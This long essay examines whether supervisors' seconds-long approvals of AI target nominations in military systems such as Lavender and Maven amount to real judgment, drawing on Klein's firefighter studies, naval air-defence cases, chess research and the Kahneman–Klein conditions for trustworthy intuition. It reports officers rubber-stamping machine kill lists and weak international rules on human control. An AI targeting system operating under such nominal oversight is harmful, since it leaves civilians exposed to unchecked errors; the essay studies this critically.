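# Whether rapid expert intuition counts as genuine judgment over machine target nominations

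## What does a person do when approving a machine's target nomination?

Several armed forces now use software that searches drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and phone records for signs of military targets. A *target nomination* is a person, object or place that the software proposes for attack, before anyone has approved it. The *supervisor* is the person who approves or refuses the nomination, whatever their rank or job title. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* cites an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in a US strike in Iraq in 2024. The investigators identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

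Supervisors sometimes approve a nomination within seconds. Such an approval could be an expert's judgment or a reflex click, and its speed doesn't show which, though critics tend to take the speed as proof that nobody decided anything. Experienced people in some occupations do choose well in seconds by *intuition*, a judgment that comes to mind quickly and without awareness of the cues behind it. They use little *deliberation*, the conscious, effortful weighing of reasons or options. The information available to the supervisor, and what he or she can do in response, matter more than the speed of the approval.

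### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a warehouse. A classifier, which is a program trained on labelled examples, compares the image with the patterns it has learned and gives it a label, perhaps "rocket launcher", and a score for how well the image fits that label. Other software adds what the military already has on the location, such as a phone that regularly turns up there or an old database entry about the warehouse. A system that watches a whole city produces far more candidates than any staff could look at, so it ranks them by score and by the commander's priorities, and shows staff only the highest-ranked.

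The supervisor sees something like a picture or a name, a label, a location and often a confidence score. A good system also lets the supervisor replay the footage, open the intercept, compare an older satellite image or ask an analyst for a second source. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army reserve officer and data scientist, points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the default. Talbert would also hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion, because people anchor on the number.

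A supervisor cannot check the candidates that the ranking dropped. Talbert calls this the triage trap and gives an example from a training exercise in which a system monitored hotel cameras for a role-player. The man lowered his head, wore a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The software had not been trained to detect this, so it ranked the right camera below stronger matches from elsewhere. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested he had left, by rewinding the footage and noticing an uneven gait. This is a single anecdote, but the mechanism is general, because examining a nomination closely reveals nothing about a better candidate that never reached the screen.

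On paper, at least, a click on the screen is also seldom the whole decision. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to describe how NATO militaries plan attacks. Their doctrine sets out a six-phase cycle, from the commander's objectives through the choice of targets and weapons to the attack and its assessment. In the second phase alone, staff analyse a target, vet the intelligence on it, validate it against the law and the commander's guidance, nominate it, and rank it on a prioritised list. The term "nominate" is therefore older than the software, and in that doctrine it refers to something staff officers do. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, and the software is now used in that part of the work.

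"Approval" can cover different acts. One officer may confirm only that a truck is a launcher. Another may decide that it is a lawful target, that the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and that the attack is worth making today. Doctrine divides these decisions among several people. In a fast campaign, one person may make them all by pressing a single button, and most of the public argument about AI targeting is about how often that happens.

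### How long an approval takes

Hardly anyone has published measurements of what people do when they approve a machine's nomination. The best-known figure, about "20 seconds" per target, comes from testimony by Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to mark people as suspected militants. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that it had marked tens of thousands of Gazans. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt the system's lists without checking why it had picked a person or looking at the raw intelligence. One source described spending the 20 seconds mainly on making sure that the person was male, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". Fortune (2024) noted that before the war,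 Israel had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

The officers also gave an error rate of about 10 percent. According to Abraham, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's nominations by hand and found that about nine in ten did have a link to Hamas, and the army then authorised wide use. That rate describes the machine's lists before any supervisor had looked at them. It also comes from checking one kind of intelligence against another, not against the truth, and a person can have a link to Hamas without being someone the law allows an army to attack. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) mentions people who were wrongly listed because they shared a name with a Hamas member or had inherited a phone number. Checking that the target is male would catch a woman who had ended up with a militant's phone,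 but would miss nearly all the other mistakes of these kinds.

The Israeli military disputes the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied using an AI system to identify militants, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. According to the Inquirer column, the military's position is that the output is only advisory and humans still make the key decisions. Both sides could be describing the same organisation, with the military stating the rule and the account reporting what some officers did under pressure. The 20-second figure comes from the testimony of a few anonymous people, and nobody outside the army can say how typical it was.

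The public evidence on the United States is about the pace of strikes. The Maven Smart System, designed by the software company Palantir, gathers intelligence from many sources and turns it into proposed targets. Arms Control Today (2026) reported that US forces used it to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Marijan puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at about 1,000, or one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long each review took, because many people review targets in parallel and planners had probably prepared much of the list well before the first day.

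Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel, rejects the idea that supervisors approve strikes in seconds. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), he writes that analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review it and a commander makes the final decision. He says preparation that once took weeks and a large staff now takes minutes and fewer people. His account is plausible and fits the doctrine that Ekelhof describes, but he gives no times for any of the reviews. He also warns that supervisors may increasingly validate the model's logic when they should be challenging it. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

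### Where the hurry comes from

Supervisors have no choice but to decide quickly only in some cases, such as when a missile or a swarm of drones is on its way and a correct answer would be useless after it arrives. Talbert accepts that in these cases machines may have to act faster than people and some guardrails have to be relaxed. But the need for speed doesn't make quick approvals good ones. In 2003, Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq trusted automated threat labels over contrary human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

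A supervisor has only minutes to decide on a fleeting target. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off before US forces could hit them, which Fecteau uses to show the consequences of slow targeting. Sometimes the attacker's own situation sets the time limit, as when an aircraft is running short of fuel. But some decisions can be made beforehand. Ekelhof notes that before the targeting cycle starts, political and military leaders pass down approved sets of targets, including priority ones that doctrine calls time-sensitive targets. The supervisor then only has to decide whether the target belongs to one of those sets and whether it is safe to strike now. In US practice for such attacks, the analyst who finds a target and the commander who authorises the strike are usually different people, so the target gets a second look without adding much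 time.

In a planned strike, there is no deadline set by the target or the weapon. A warehouse, for example, will still be there tomorrow. If a supervisor spends only 20 seconds reviewing it, the reason is the length of the queue or the commander's demand for targets, and the people in charge could change either. Talbert thinks that in planned strikes, skipping judgment does more damage than delay.

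The Lavender nominations mix the last two cases. A man on the list might be at a known address for only a few hours, so the chance to attack was brief. But officers could have examined whether he was a fighter days earlier, with the file open. They spent the 20 seconds on that question, which was not urgent. Expert intuition is easiest to defend when nobody could have taken longer. For a planned strike, where more time was available, a defender of fast approvals has to explain why anyone should rely on intuition.

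### What policy asks for

The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's rule on autonomy in weapons, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not list what to check. The rule covers the design of weapon systems, and software that only recommends targets to a staff officer is not obviously a weapon system. Ekelhof remarked in 2018 that people used phrases of this kind without agreeing on what they meant, or on whether the control should apply to the weapon, to certain functions or to each attack; this remains roughly true.

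The wording on human judgment and control in United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons has changed within the past year. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft from the treaty's expert group, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both judgment and control. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and Turkey's delegate quoted it as saying "control and human judgment", where "human" modifies only "judgment". According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey added that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

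The agreed elements also concern a particular kind of weapon. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes their characterisation of it as a system able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A strike that waits for a supervisor's approval would seem to fall outside that characterisation, but Sari thinks the boundary is less clear. The text covers loose combinations of components and depends on what they are *capable* of, so it might include a nominating program that could also send targets directly to a weapon. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, the United States and Russia forced the deletion of a provision that would have required humans to review AI-identified military targets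 before an attack.

The treaty's review conference in November 2026 did not restore it. Most states there wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The instrument has no settled content or legal status, so for now a supervisor who approves a nomination works under the ordinary law of armed conflict and national rules. Neither the US directive nor the UN text defines the judgment it calls for.

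### Accuracy is one question and judgment is another

People often conflate two complaints about fast approval. One is that it lets through too many *false nominations*, which are nominations that do not fit the rules of attack, such as a civilian listed as a fighter. The other is that it is not a decision at all, whatever the results.

A supervisor can be right about most nominations without adding anything to the machine's accuracy. If 10 percent of nominations are false, the figure given for Lavender, then 100 out of 1,000 are false, and a supervisor who approves everything without looking is right 900 times. Suppose another supervisor refuses 50 of the false nominations and, by mistake, 50 good ones. This supervisor approves 900, of which 850 are sound, so the share of errors among the approvals falls from 10 percent to about 5.6. Judging whether supervisors add anything requires data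 on what they refuse, which armies do not publish. There is also little evidence on the combined results of supervisor and machine. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that the introduction of Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

The supervisor who approves everything can be mostly accurate without exercising any judgment. People can also weigh a nomination and still be wrong because the intelligence is bad. On Fecteau's account, this happened when reviewers validated the strike that hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Research on when quick decisions are reliable will have to establish whether quick approvals are accurate, but whether they involve judgment depends on what a judgment is and whether recognising something in a few seconds can be one.

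## How do experts make good decisions in seconds?

In 1984 the US Army asked for research on how people make life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure. Gary Klein, a psychologist, got the funding and chose to study firefighters. The studies he had read implied that nobody could make a good decision in under half an hour, yet fire commanders did it routinely. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls that the first commander he interviewed, who had fought fires for 16 years, couldn't think of a single decision he had ever made and said he just followed procedures. When Klein asked to see the manual, the commander said that nobody had written the procedures down and that "you just know."

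Another commander described a routine house fire. He saw smoke at the back, took it for a kitchen fire and sent a crew in through the house with a hose. Klein asked why they had not stayed outside, where it was safer, and sprayed water through a back window. The commander explained that this would have pushed the fire further into the house, whereas a crew working from the inside drives it out. He would have fought it from outside if another house had been close enough to catch fire. So he had a reason for his choice and knew when the alternative would be better, but during the fire he had not felt he was making a choice. Klein still counts it as a decision, because an alternative existed and someone with less experience might have taken it.

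### Recognition and mental simulation

Klein calls this a *recognition-primed decision* (RPD), in which a person recognises a situation as a familiar type and checks the first action that comes to mind. According to Klein, Orasanu and colleagues in *Decision Making in Action* (1993), a person who recognises the type of situation knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are achievable and what people typically do in response.

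In one of Klein's cases, a commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke from the front. Through a basement window at the side, he saw fire in the laundry chute and recognised it as a vertical fire that had only just started. His goal was to put it out before it spread, and the cue that mattered was how far up the chute it had got. He expected his crews to be able to get above it, so he sent them to the first and second floors with hoses.

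The crews called back that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander returned to the front of the building, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and realised that the fire had climbed the chute and run along the top corridor. He stopped trying to put it out, called for more crews and had his people search the building room by room. Everyone got out, though the building burned. He learned within minutes that he had misread the fire, because he had a definite expectation and his crews reported that it had failed. In Klein's account, a violated expectation is the main signal that a person has misread the situation and needs to look again.

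Recognition also produces an action, but the person still has to check whether it will work in this case. Experienced people do this by *mental simulation*, imagining how the action would play out. This is the deliberate step in a recognition-primed decision. Klein learned most about it from the rescue of a woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and landed, barely conscious, on the struts of a road sign. The commander's standard tool was a harness that snaps on at the shoulders and thighs. He pictured his crew sitting her up to put it on and saw that everyone might fall. He pictured attaching it from behind and saw her back bending dangerously as they lifted. He rejected a few more ideas this way. Then he thought of a ladder belt, the wide belt that secures a firefighter to a ladder, imagined the whole lift and found nothing wrong.

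The commander went ahead, and the woman slid out of the ladder belt. These belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she was slender and wore a thin sweater. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander had used mental simulation to reject several bad ideas, but he didn't think to imagine the flaw in this one.

He considered the options one at a time and chose the first that seemed workable, without comparing them to find the best. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. It suits firefighting because a fire keeps growing while people decide what to do.

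Klein's account combines pattern matching with deliberation, though critics and admirers of fast decisions often reduce it to "trust your gut". He has written that pattern matching alone would be too risky, because it sometimes produces flawed options, and that deliberation alone would be too slow. But in the simplest cases, the person recognises the situation and acts without deliberating. When the situation is unclear, they deliberate about what is going on, often by building a story that would explain the evidence. When they have no time to imagine how an option would play out, they do the first thing that experience suggests.

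### What the interviews establish

Klein's team asked commanders to go back over more than 30 difficult city fires. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, reports that the team examined 156 decision points and that the commanders had made more than 80 percent of the decisions in less than a minute. The commanders said they had not compared any options, although the researchers had expected people under that much pressure to compare a couple. Coders classified 80 percent of the decisions as recognition-primed, and Klein has since given the general range as 80 to 90 percent.

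That range is too high for hard decisions. Klein and colleagues tabulated the results of several studies:

| People studied | Decision points | Decisions by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, all decisions | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, difficult decisions only | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, difficult decisions only | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
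| Tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers, no time pressure | 51 | 60% |

Much of the drop comes from what the researchers counted. The 80 percent includes trivial decisions made during difficult fires. Coders also classified a decision as a comparison if there was any sign that the person had weighed two options, even briefly, which lowered the share attributed to recognition. Pairs of coders agreed on 87 to 94 percent of cases, so the classification was not arbitrary. These results suggest that experts decide by recognition very often, but also compare options a good deal of the time on hard problems. The wildfire commanders used recognition for 56 percent of decisions about the fire but only 39 percent of decisions about people, such as whether to relieve someone of command.

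The novices' results most weaken the case for treating fast recognition as a sign of skill. Novices used it for about 15 of 33 decisions, against 28 of 48 for the experts, and chance alone could produce a gap that small. A person can act on the first idea that comes to mind even when it is a bad one, and the percentages describe only how people decided, not how well.

The method is also limited because Klein relied on what commanders remembered, and he concedes that people distort their accounts through poor memory or for other reasons. He treats such interviews as a source of ideas and hypotheses. In 1993 he answered the objection that commanders might have compared options unconsciously by saying that nobody can prove a negative, so anyone who believes they did has to show it. His answer seems right about the comparison, but it doesn't make the commanders' memories more reliable.

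Researchers in this tradition often choose experts by their reputation among colleagues or their years of service, and Klein acknowledges that when a task has no right answer, he treats the experts' own strategies as the standard. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against treating a style of reasoning as the mark of an expert and prefer to define expertise as reproducible superior performance. By that definition, the firefighter studies mostly show how respected commanders believe they think. Evidence that their thinking works has to come from tasks where performance can be scored.

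### Officers at radar screens

Naval air defence is closer to targeting than firefighting is, because the central problem is identifying an object on a screen. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser with the Aegis radar and weapons system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. The Navy then paid for research on how such crews make decisions.

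For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (1993), Kaempf, Miller and Wolf interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about 14 real incidents and identified 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were about what was going on, and most of the rest were about what to do. When choosing an action, the officers compared options only 5 percent of the time.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) summarises a related analysis of how officers assessed a contact. In 87 percent of cases they used feature matching, comparing what they saw with things they had met before. In 12 percent they built a story to explain events that matched nothing familiar. They chose what to do 94 percent of the time by recognising which tactic the rules of engagement called for.

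These findings also come from interviews and have the same weakness. But the Navy also watched experienced teams make errors in simulators as they worked through crowded scenarios with ambiguous contacts. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033. They remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or the reverse. Some decided early that a contact was a threat and kept that view whatever information came in afterwards, and some judged a contact by what a similar one had done earlier. Klein's commander in the apartment fire dropped his first assessment as soon as his crews contradicted it, but skilled officers under stress, reading numbers on a screen instead of watching smoke, didn't always do the same.

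Building a story can also go badly wrong. In 1973 a Libyan airliner strayed off course over Sinai, which Israel then held. When Israeli fighters intercepted it, it seemed to prepare for landing and then turned west, as if to escape. The Israeli general in charge tried to imagine why an honest airline pilot would behave like that. He couldn't, and took this as evidence that the flight was not legitimate. He ordered his pilots to force it down, and more than 100 people died. Klein analysed this as a recognition-primed decision and wrote that even in hindsight it was hard to specify a better strategy. That is too generous, because the general's test depended on the innocent explanations he could think of, and an air force officer knows many more stories about hostile pilots than about lost and frightened ones.

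### First moves in chess

Chess moves can be scored, which makes chess a good test of Klein's claim that an expert's first idea is usually good enough. Klein and three co-workers gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions and recorded the first move each player mentioned, even if they later chose another. Grandmasters had already analysed the positions and awarded points to the 20 of 124 legal moves they considered playable. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 were playable, or nearly two-thirds, compared with about a sixth expected from picking at random.

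This strongly supports the claim, and it also quantifies Klein's worry about relying on pattern matching alone. In 23 of 64 cases, the grandmasters gave no credit to a skilled player's first idea.

More recent work suggests that the advantage of the first idea depends heavily on the player's skill. In 2022 Medvegy and co-workers tested 34 players, some of them grandmasters. The quality of the moves fell from the first idea to the second to the third, and the masters did no better with extra time. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 club and tournament players, who were generally weaker. The players had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 more to add others and then four minutes to settle on the best. Their first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and they stuck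 with the first move only 37 percent of the time.

These were practised players, many of them stronger than most people who call themselves good at chess, but they fell short of the level at which a player's first idea deserves special trust. Years of experience would not have distinguished them from the masters. It would be even harder to tell who had reached a comparable level in the Navy or an intelligence unit, where there is no equivalent of a chess rating.

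Other chess research offers mixed evidence on how much experts lose by hurrying. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) reviews a 1988 experiment in which masters played about as well at 5 seconds a move as at 120, while weaker players did worse with less time. The main evidence it describes on the other side comes from Moxley and colleagues (2012), who let players think for five minutes and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. In complex positions, players of every level tended to improve on their first move.

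Chassy and colleagues object that this experiment didn't test intuition, because players usually study a position for a couple of minutes before they mention any move. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify deciding quickly. If a move that comes after two minutes of study still improves with more thought, a move that comes after five seconds presumably has at least as much room to improve. Masters seem to lose little by moving quickly in ordinary positions, but even they play better with more time in complicated ones.

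Chassy and colleagues tested something closer to what an Aegis officer does. They showed 63 chess players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, a position for five seconds, then asked which side was ahead and by how much. They compared the answers with those of a chess program. A player's rating accounted for 44 percent of the variation in error, a large share for such a short look. All groups typically answered in two to three seconds, so the better players were more accurate but not faster. Judgments were worse when the board was crowded.

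Neuroscience News describes a study of professional games in which faster moves tended to be better, even after the researchers allowed for time pressure and the complexity of the position. This is probably because players move quickly when they see the answer and slow down when they don't. An expert's speed therefore varies with the case, so spending 20 seconds on every nomination, easy or hard, would not be a sign of skill.

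Chess is unusually orderly, and its lessons may not carry over to messier fields. *When should I trust my gut?*, a 2012 paper, offers some evidence that they can. In its two laboratory studies, subjects judged basketball or told real designer handbags from fakes, and in both, intuition did better relative to analysis among those with high expertise. Such experts have had the chance to learn from their mistakes, which not every job provides.

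### HMS Gloucester

A famous case of a correct decision in seconds about a military target comes from the 1991 Gulf War. Michael Riley was watching the radar on HMS Gloucester, a British destroyer, when a blip appeared off the coast. It looked exactly like the American jets that flew back over the sea to their carrier, but Riley thought, correctly, that it was an Iraqi Silkworm, a missile built to sink ships. Gloucester fired two missiles less than 50 seconds after the radar first detected the threat, according to a Royal Navy commander in an Associated Press report from the time, quoted by the military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. One of them hit the Silkworm, which came down about 700 yards from the battleship USS Missouri.

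Riley said afterwards that he had known the blip was a missile because it was moving faster than an aircraft. When experts went back over the radar tapes, they found that he couldn't have worked out its speed in the time he had. Connors gives their eventual explanation in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*. The missile flew lower than the jets, so it took longer to emerge from the ground clutter, the radar echoes from the land, and first showed up further out to sea than a jet would have. To someone used to seeing jets appear near the shore, it seemed to have got there unusually fast.

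So Riley responded to a real sign but misdescribed it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check an expert's intuition by asking for reasons. If an officer had challenged Riley on the spot, Riley would have given a reason that the tapes refuted, and a careful superior might have overruled a correct call. It also slightly weakens the interview studies, because the fire commanders could have been wrong in the same way when they told Klein which cues they had used. Whether such a decision counts as a judgment when the person making it cannot state its real basis is a question for philosophy and law.

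Connors credits Riley's success to his long experience of watching American jets return, but doesn't say how many he had seen. The coalition's air campaign had been running for more than five weeks, so he had had time to see a great many. He is unlikely to have seen many Silkworms, but he knew thoroughly how returning jets normally looked, and he noticed that this blip was different. This was the kind of violated expectation that Klein describes, except that Riley could feel it without being able to say what it was.

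One success doesn't show how often such feelings are right. Writers retell the story of Gloucester because the missile was real. An officer who had the same feeling about a friendly aircraft and fired would appear in an accident inquiry, but if the officer held fire, the mistaken feeling would go unrecorded.

### When software supplies the first option

A fire commander looks at a scene and comes up with an action. A supervisor receives a proposed action and a label classifying the scene, and has to decide whether to let the action go ahead. Klein's research doesn't cover that task. The chess results about first moves all concern moves that the players thought of themselves, and Raab and colleagues distinguish such experiments from those in which people choose from options they are given. An expert's first idea tends to be good because of years of practice. When the first idea comes from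 a classifier, its quality depends on the classifier, and supervisors' experience can help only if they use it to test the proposal.

The machine's label makes it harder for a supervisor to judge a target independently. Experts use recognition to decide where to look and what to expect, and a nomination does some of this for them. In a picture of a truck with a long tube on the back, the tube stands out once the software has labeled the truck "rocket launcher". A supervisor who first saw the picture without the label might notice a building site next to the truck and think of drainpipes. Naval officers in simulators have clung to threat assessments they made themselves, and a supervisor with the same habit would cling to the software's.

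Klein's model also implies that an expert with no time for mental simulation carries out the first option. A fire commander's first option comes from 20 years of fighting fires, but the first option for a supervisor reviewing a nomination is the strike that the software proposed, so approving it without mental simulation adds nothing to the software's proposal.

To do what Klein's experts do, a supervisor would have to run two mental simulations. The first is to work backwards and check whether an innocent person or an ordinary object could have produced these signs, the test the Israeli general failed. The second is to work forwards through the strike and check who else will be in the building when the weapon arrives. The Lavender officer who mainly checked that the target was male ran neither simulation. Nobody has published measurements of how long this takes, but someone who knows the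 neighbourhood and has the footage open might manage a rough version in 20 seconds.

Firefighters also get a second chance that supervisors usually lack. The commander at the apartment building acted on a wrong reading, but his crews' reports corrected his mistake in time to save the people inside. Recognition-primed decisions often work this way, with people acting, watching what happens and adjusting. Satisficing is sensible when a mediocre first step can be corrected. After a strike, the evidence that an expectation was wrong may be a body in the rubble, so all the testing has to happen beforehand.

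Klein's findings indicate which nominations don't suit recognition. He found that people tend to decide by recognition when they are experienced, time is short and conditions keep changing, and to switch to analysis when the data are abstract and alphanumeric or when they have to justify the choice to others. A person can learn to recognise a vehicle in drone video. A Lavender nomination is a name on a list with a score based on phone records and contacts. That is abstract data, and a decision to kill someone needs more justification than almost any other, so by Klein's criteria the nomination calls for analysis. An officer who approves it in seconds may feel as sure as a fire commander, but the screen shows little that experience could help interpret.

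Experts could still use rapid recognition to judge some machine nominations. Suppose an analyst who has watched thousands of hours of footage of military vehicles sees the video before the label and immediately recognizes the vehicle as a launcher. The software directed the analyst to the vehicle, but the analyst identified it. Hiding the confidence score at first, as Talbert proposes, would help preserve this order. But the analyst would also need to know what ordinary trucks look like on that road, as Riley knew ordinary jets, and that is hard to learn from a queue that shows only suspicious vehicles.

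The Navy's designers faced a similar choice in the 1990s. Morrison and colleagues decided that their display for Aegis officers should not filter or heavily process the data, and should leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. The display assessed threats and listed the evidence for and against each assessment, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it. They tried an early version with eight expert teams in a simulator. With the display, the teams needed less talk to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Software that searches a whole city for targets has to filter, so it cannot follow the Navy's rule in full, but it could still show a supervisor the evidence against its own label.

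## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

Gary Klein came to trust experts by interviewing fire commanders, whereas the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distrust of them began with his own judgments. While serving in the Israeli army's psychological research unit in the mid-1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and a personal interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well that person would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this feeling the *illusion of validity*.

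In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein advise anyone who wonders whether to trust an intuition to examine the task and how the person learned it. The two men came from different research traditions. Kahneman helped found heuristics and biases, which studies the mental shortcuts that lead people into systematic errors, while Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work. They spent several years looking for the point where they disagreed, and subtitled the paper "A Failure to Disagree". Their remaining differences were mostly matters of taste. Kahneman enjoyed the comeuppance of overconfident pseudo-experts, and Klein enjoyed stories of bureaucratic procedures that failed.

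### Valid cues and practice with feedback

Both men accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something in memory, which supplies the answer. Skilled intuition therefore needs an environment with *valid cues*, observable signs that have a stable relation to the fact in question. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

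Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. A 1993 study found nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew, much like the radar officer on HMS Gloucester. The researchers took them through particular cases and identified a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature and a few of which meant the opposite in adults. They confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and built a training course on them. The nurses also found out fairly soon whether they were right, because an infected baby develops obvious symptoms. Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses suspected an infection that wasn't there, so the case is better evidence that the skill exists than of how reliable it is.

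Stock traders get plenty of practice and see clear results every day. They still can't learn to predict the price of a particular stock, because if public information could predict it, the price would already reflect that information. Some traders do well for a while by luck and mistake it for skill. Kahneman's assessments of officers failed for a similar reason. He got feedback but could learn little from it, because his tests and interviews apparently contained few signs of how someone would later perform.

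Kahneman and Klein set no minimum amount of practice. Chess masters need something like 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats after a few examples. Larrick and Feiler add that some players have become grandmasters in only 3,000 hours, and that people stop improving once their work stops challenging them. Long service in a job of mostly easy cases is therefore weak evidence of skill.

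Establishing whether an environment has valid cues is harder. When Philip Tetlock began studying experts' long-term political forecasts, it was not obvious whether such cues existed. Fifteen years later, the experts had clearly done no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible. For most jobs, nobody has kept a record like Tetlock's, so a claim that the cues are valid is an educated guess.

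Where cues are weak, simple formulas tend to do better than experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63, the human was more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. They attribute this to consistency, since a formula applies weak cues the same way every time, while people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. An expert who overrules such a formula on a hunch will rarely improve on it, so adding a human check doesn't automatically make a system more accurate. But a formula has this advantage only when there is a reliable measure of outcomes, a body of similar cases and conditions that don't change much.

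### Kind and wicked environments

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, sorted environments by the quality of their feedback. Feedback is accurate and reliable in a *kind* environment and absent or biased in a *wicked* one, as the education blog Learning Spy explains in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Hogarth gives a meteorologist as an example of someone well placed to develop good intuitions.

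His most striking wicked case is a hospital physician of the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and the patients did fall ill, because he was infecting them by not washing his hands between patients.

This physician's feedback was fairly quick and unequivocal, so it would meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition as they word it. They instead treat the case under their first condition, as an environment whose regularities mislead. Either way, the case shows that feedback must also be independent of the judgment, because otherwise an expert can spend a career having mistakes confirmed.

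Hogarth and two co-authors later developed the idea in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, which Brooker (2019) recommends in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. Hogarth and his co-authors separate the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it, and call an environment kind when the two match closely. On this view, a person can get excellent feedback in training and still be unprepared because the job differs from the training in an important way.

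In a 2004 experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, physicians diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a list of the signs visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first. Experienced family doctors and dermatologists did worse, even though the list was accurate. They had learned to diagnose by looking for themselves, and the list seems to have interfered with that.

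### Why confidence is a poor guide

A guess that comes from a mental shortcut feels the same as real recognition. Kahneman and Klein argue that experts can be good at noticing when something in the world departs from a familiar pattern, but that people have no comparable ability to notice where their own thoughts come from. Their example is anchoring. Researchers ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average price, their answers can differ by as much as half the gap between those two figures. The people affected confidently deny that the first question influenced them.

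People's confidence depends largely on how well their information fits together, and much less on how good it is. Weak, repetitive evidence makes a coherent story, so people are more confident in the conclusion than they should be. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90 percent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 percent of the time.

Klein had met experts who seemed to know their limits. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse to answer questions outside their competence. He and Kahneman attributed this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Confidence therefore seems to be most informative in jobs that already meet the conditions for reliable intuition, so an outsider deciding whether to believe a confident expert still has to check those conditions.

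### Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that decision researchers and cognitive scientists had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of expert. Decision researchers had found poor performance, mostly in fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had found real skill, mostly in fields with static subject matter, such as physics.

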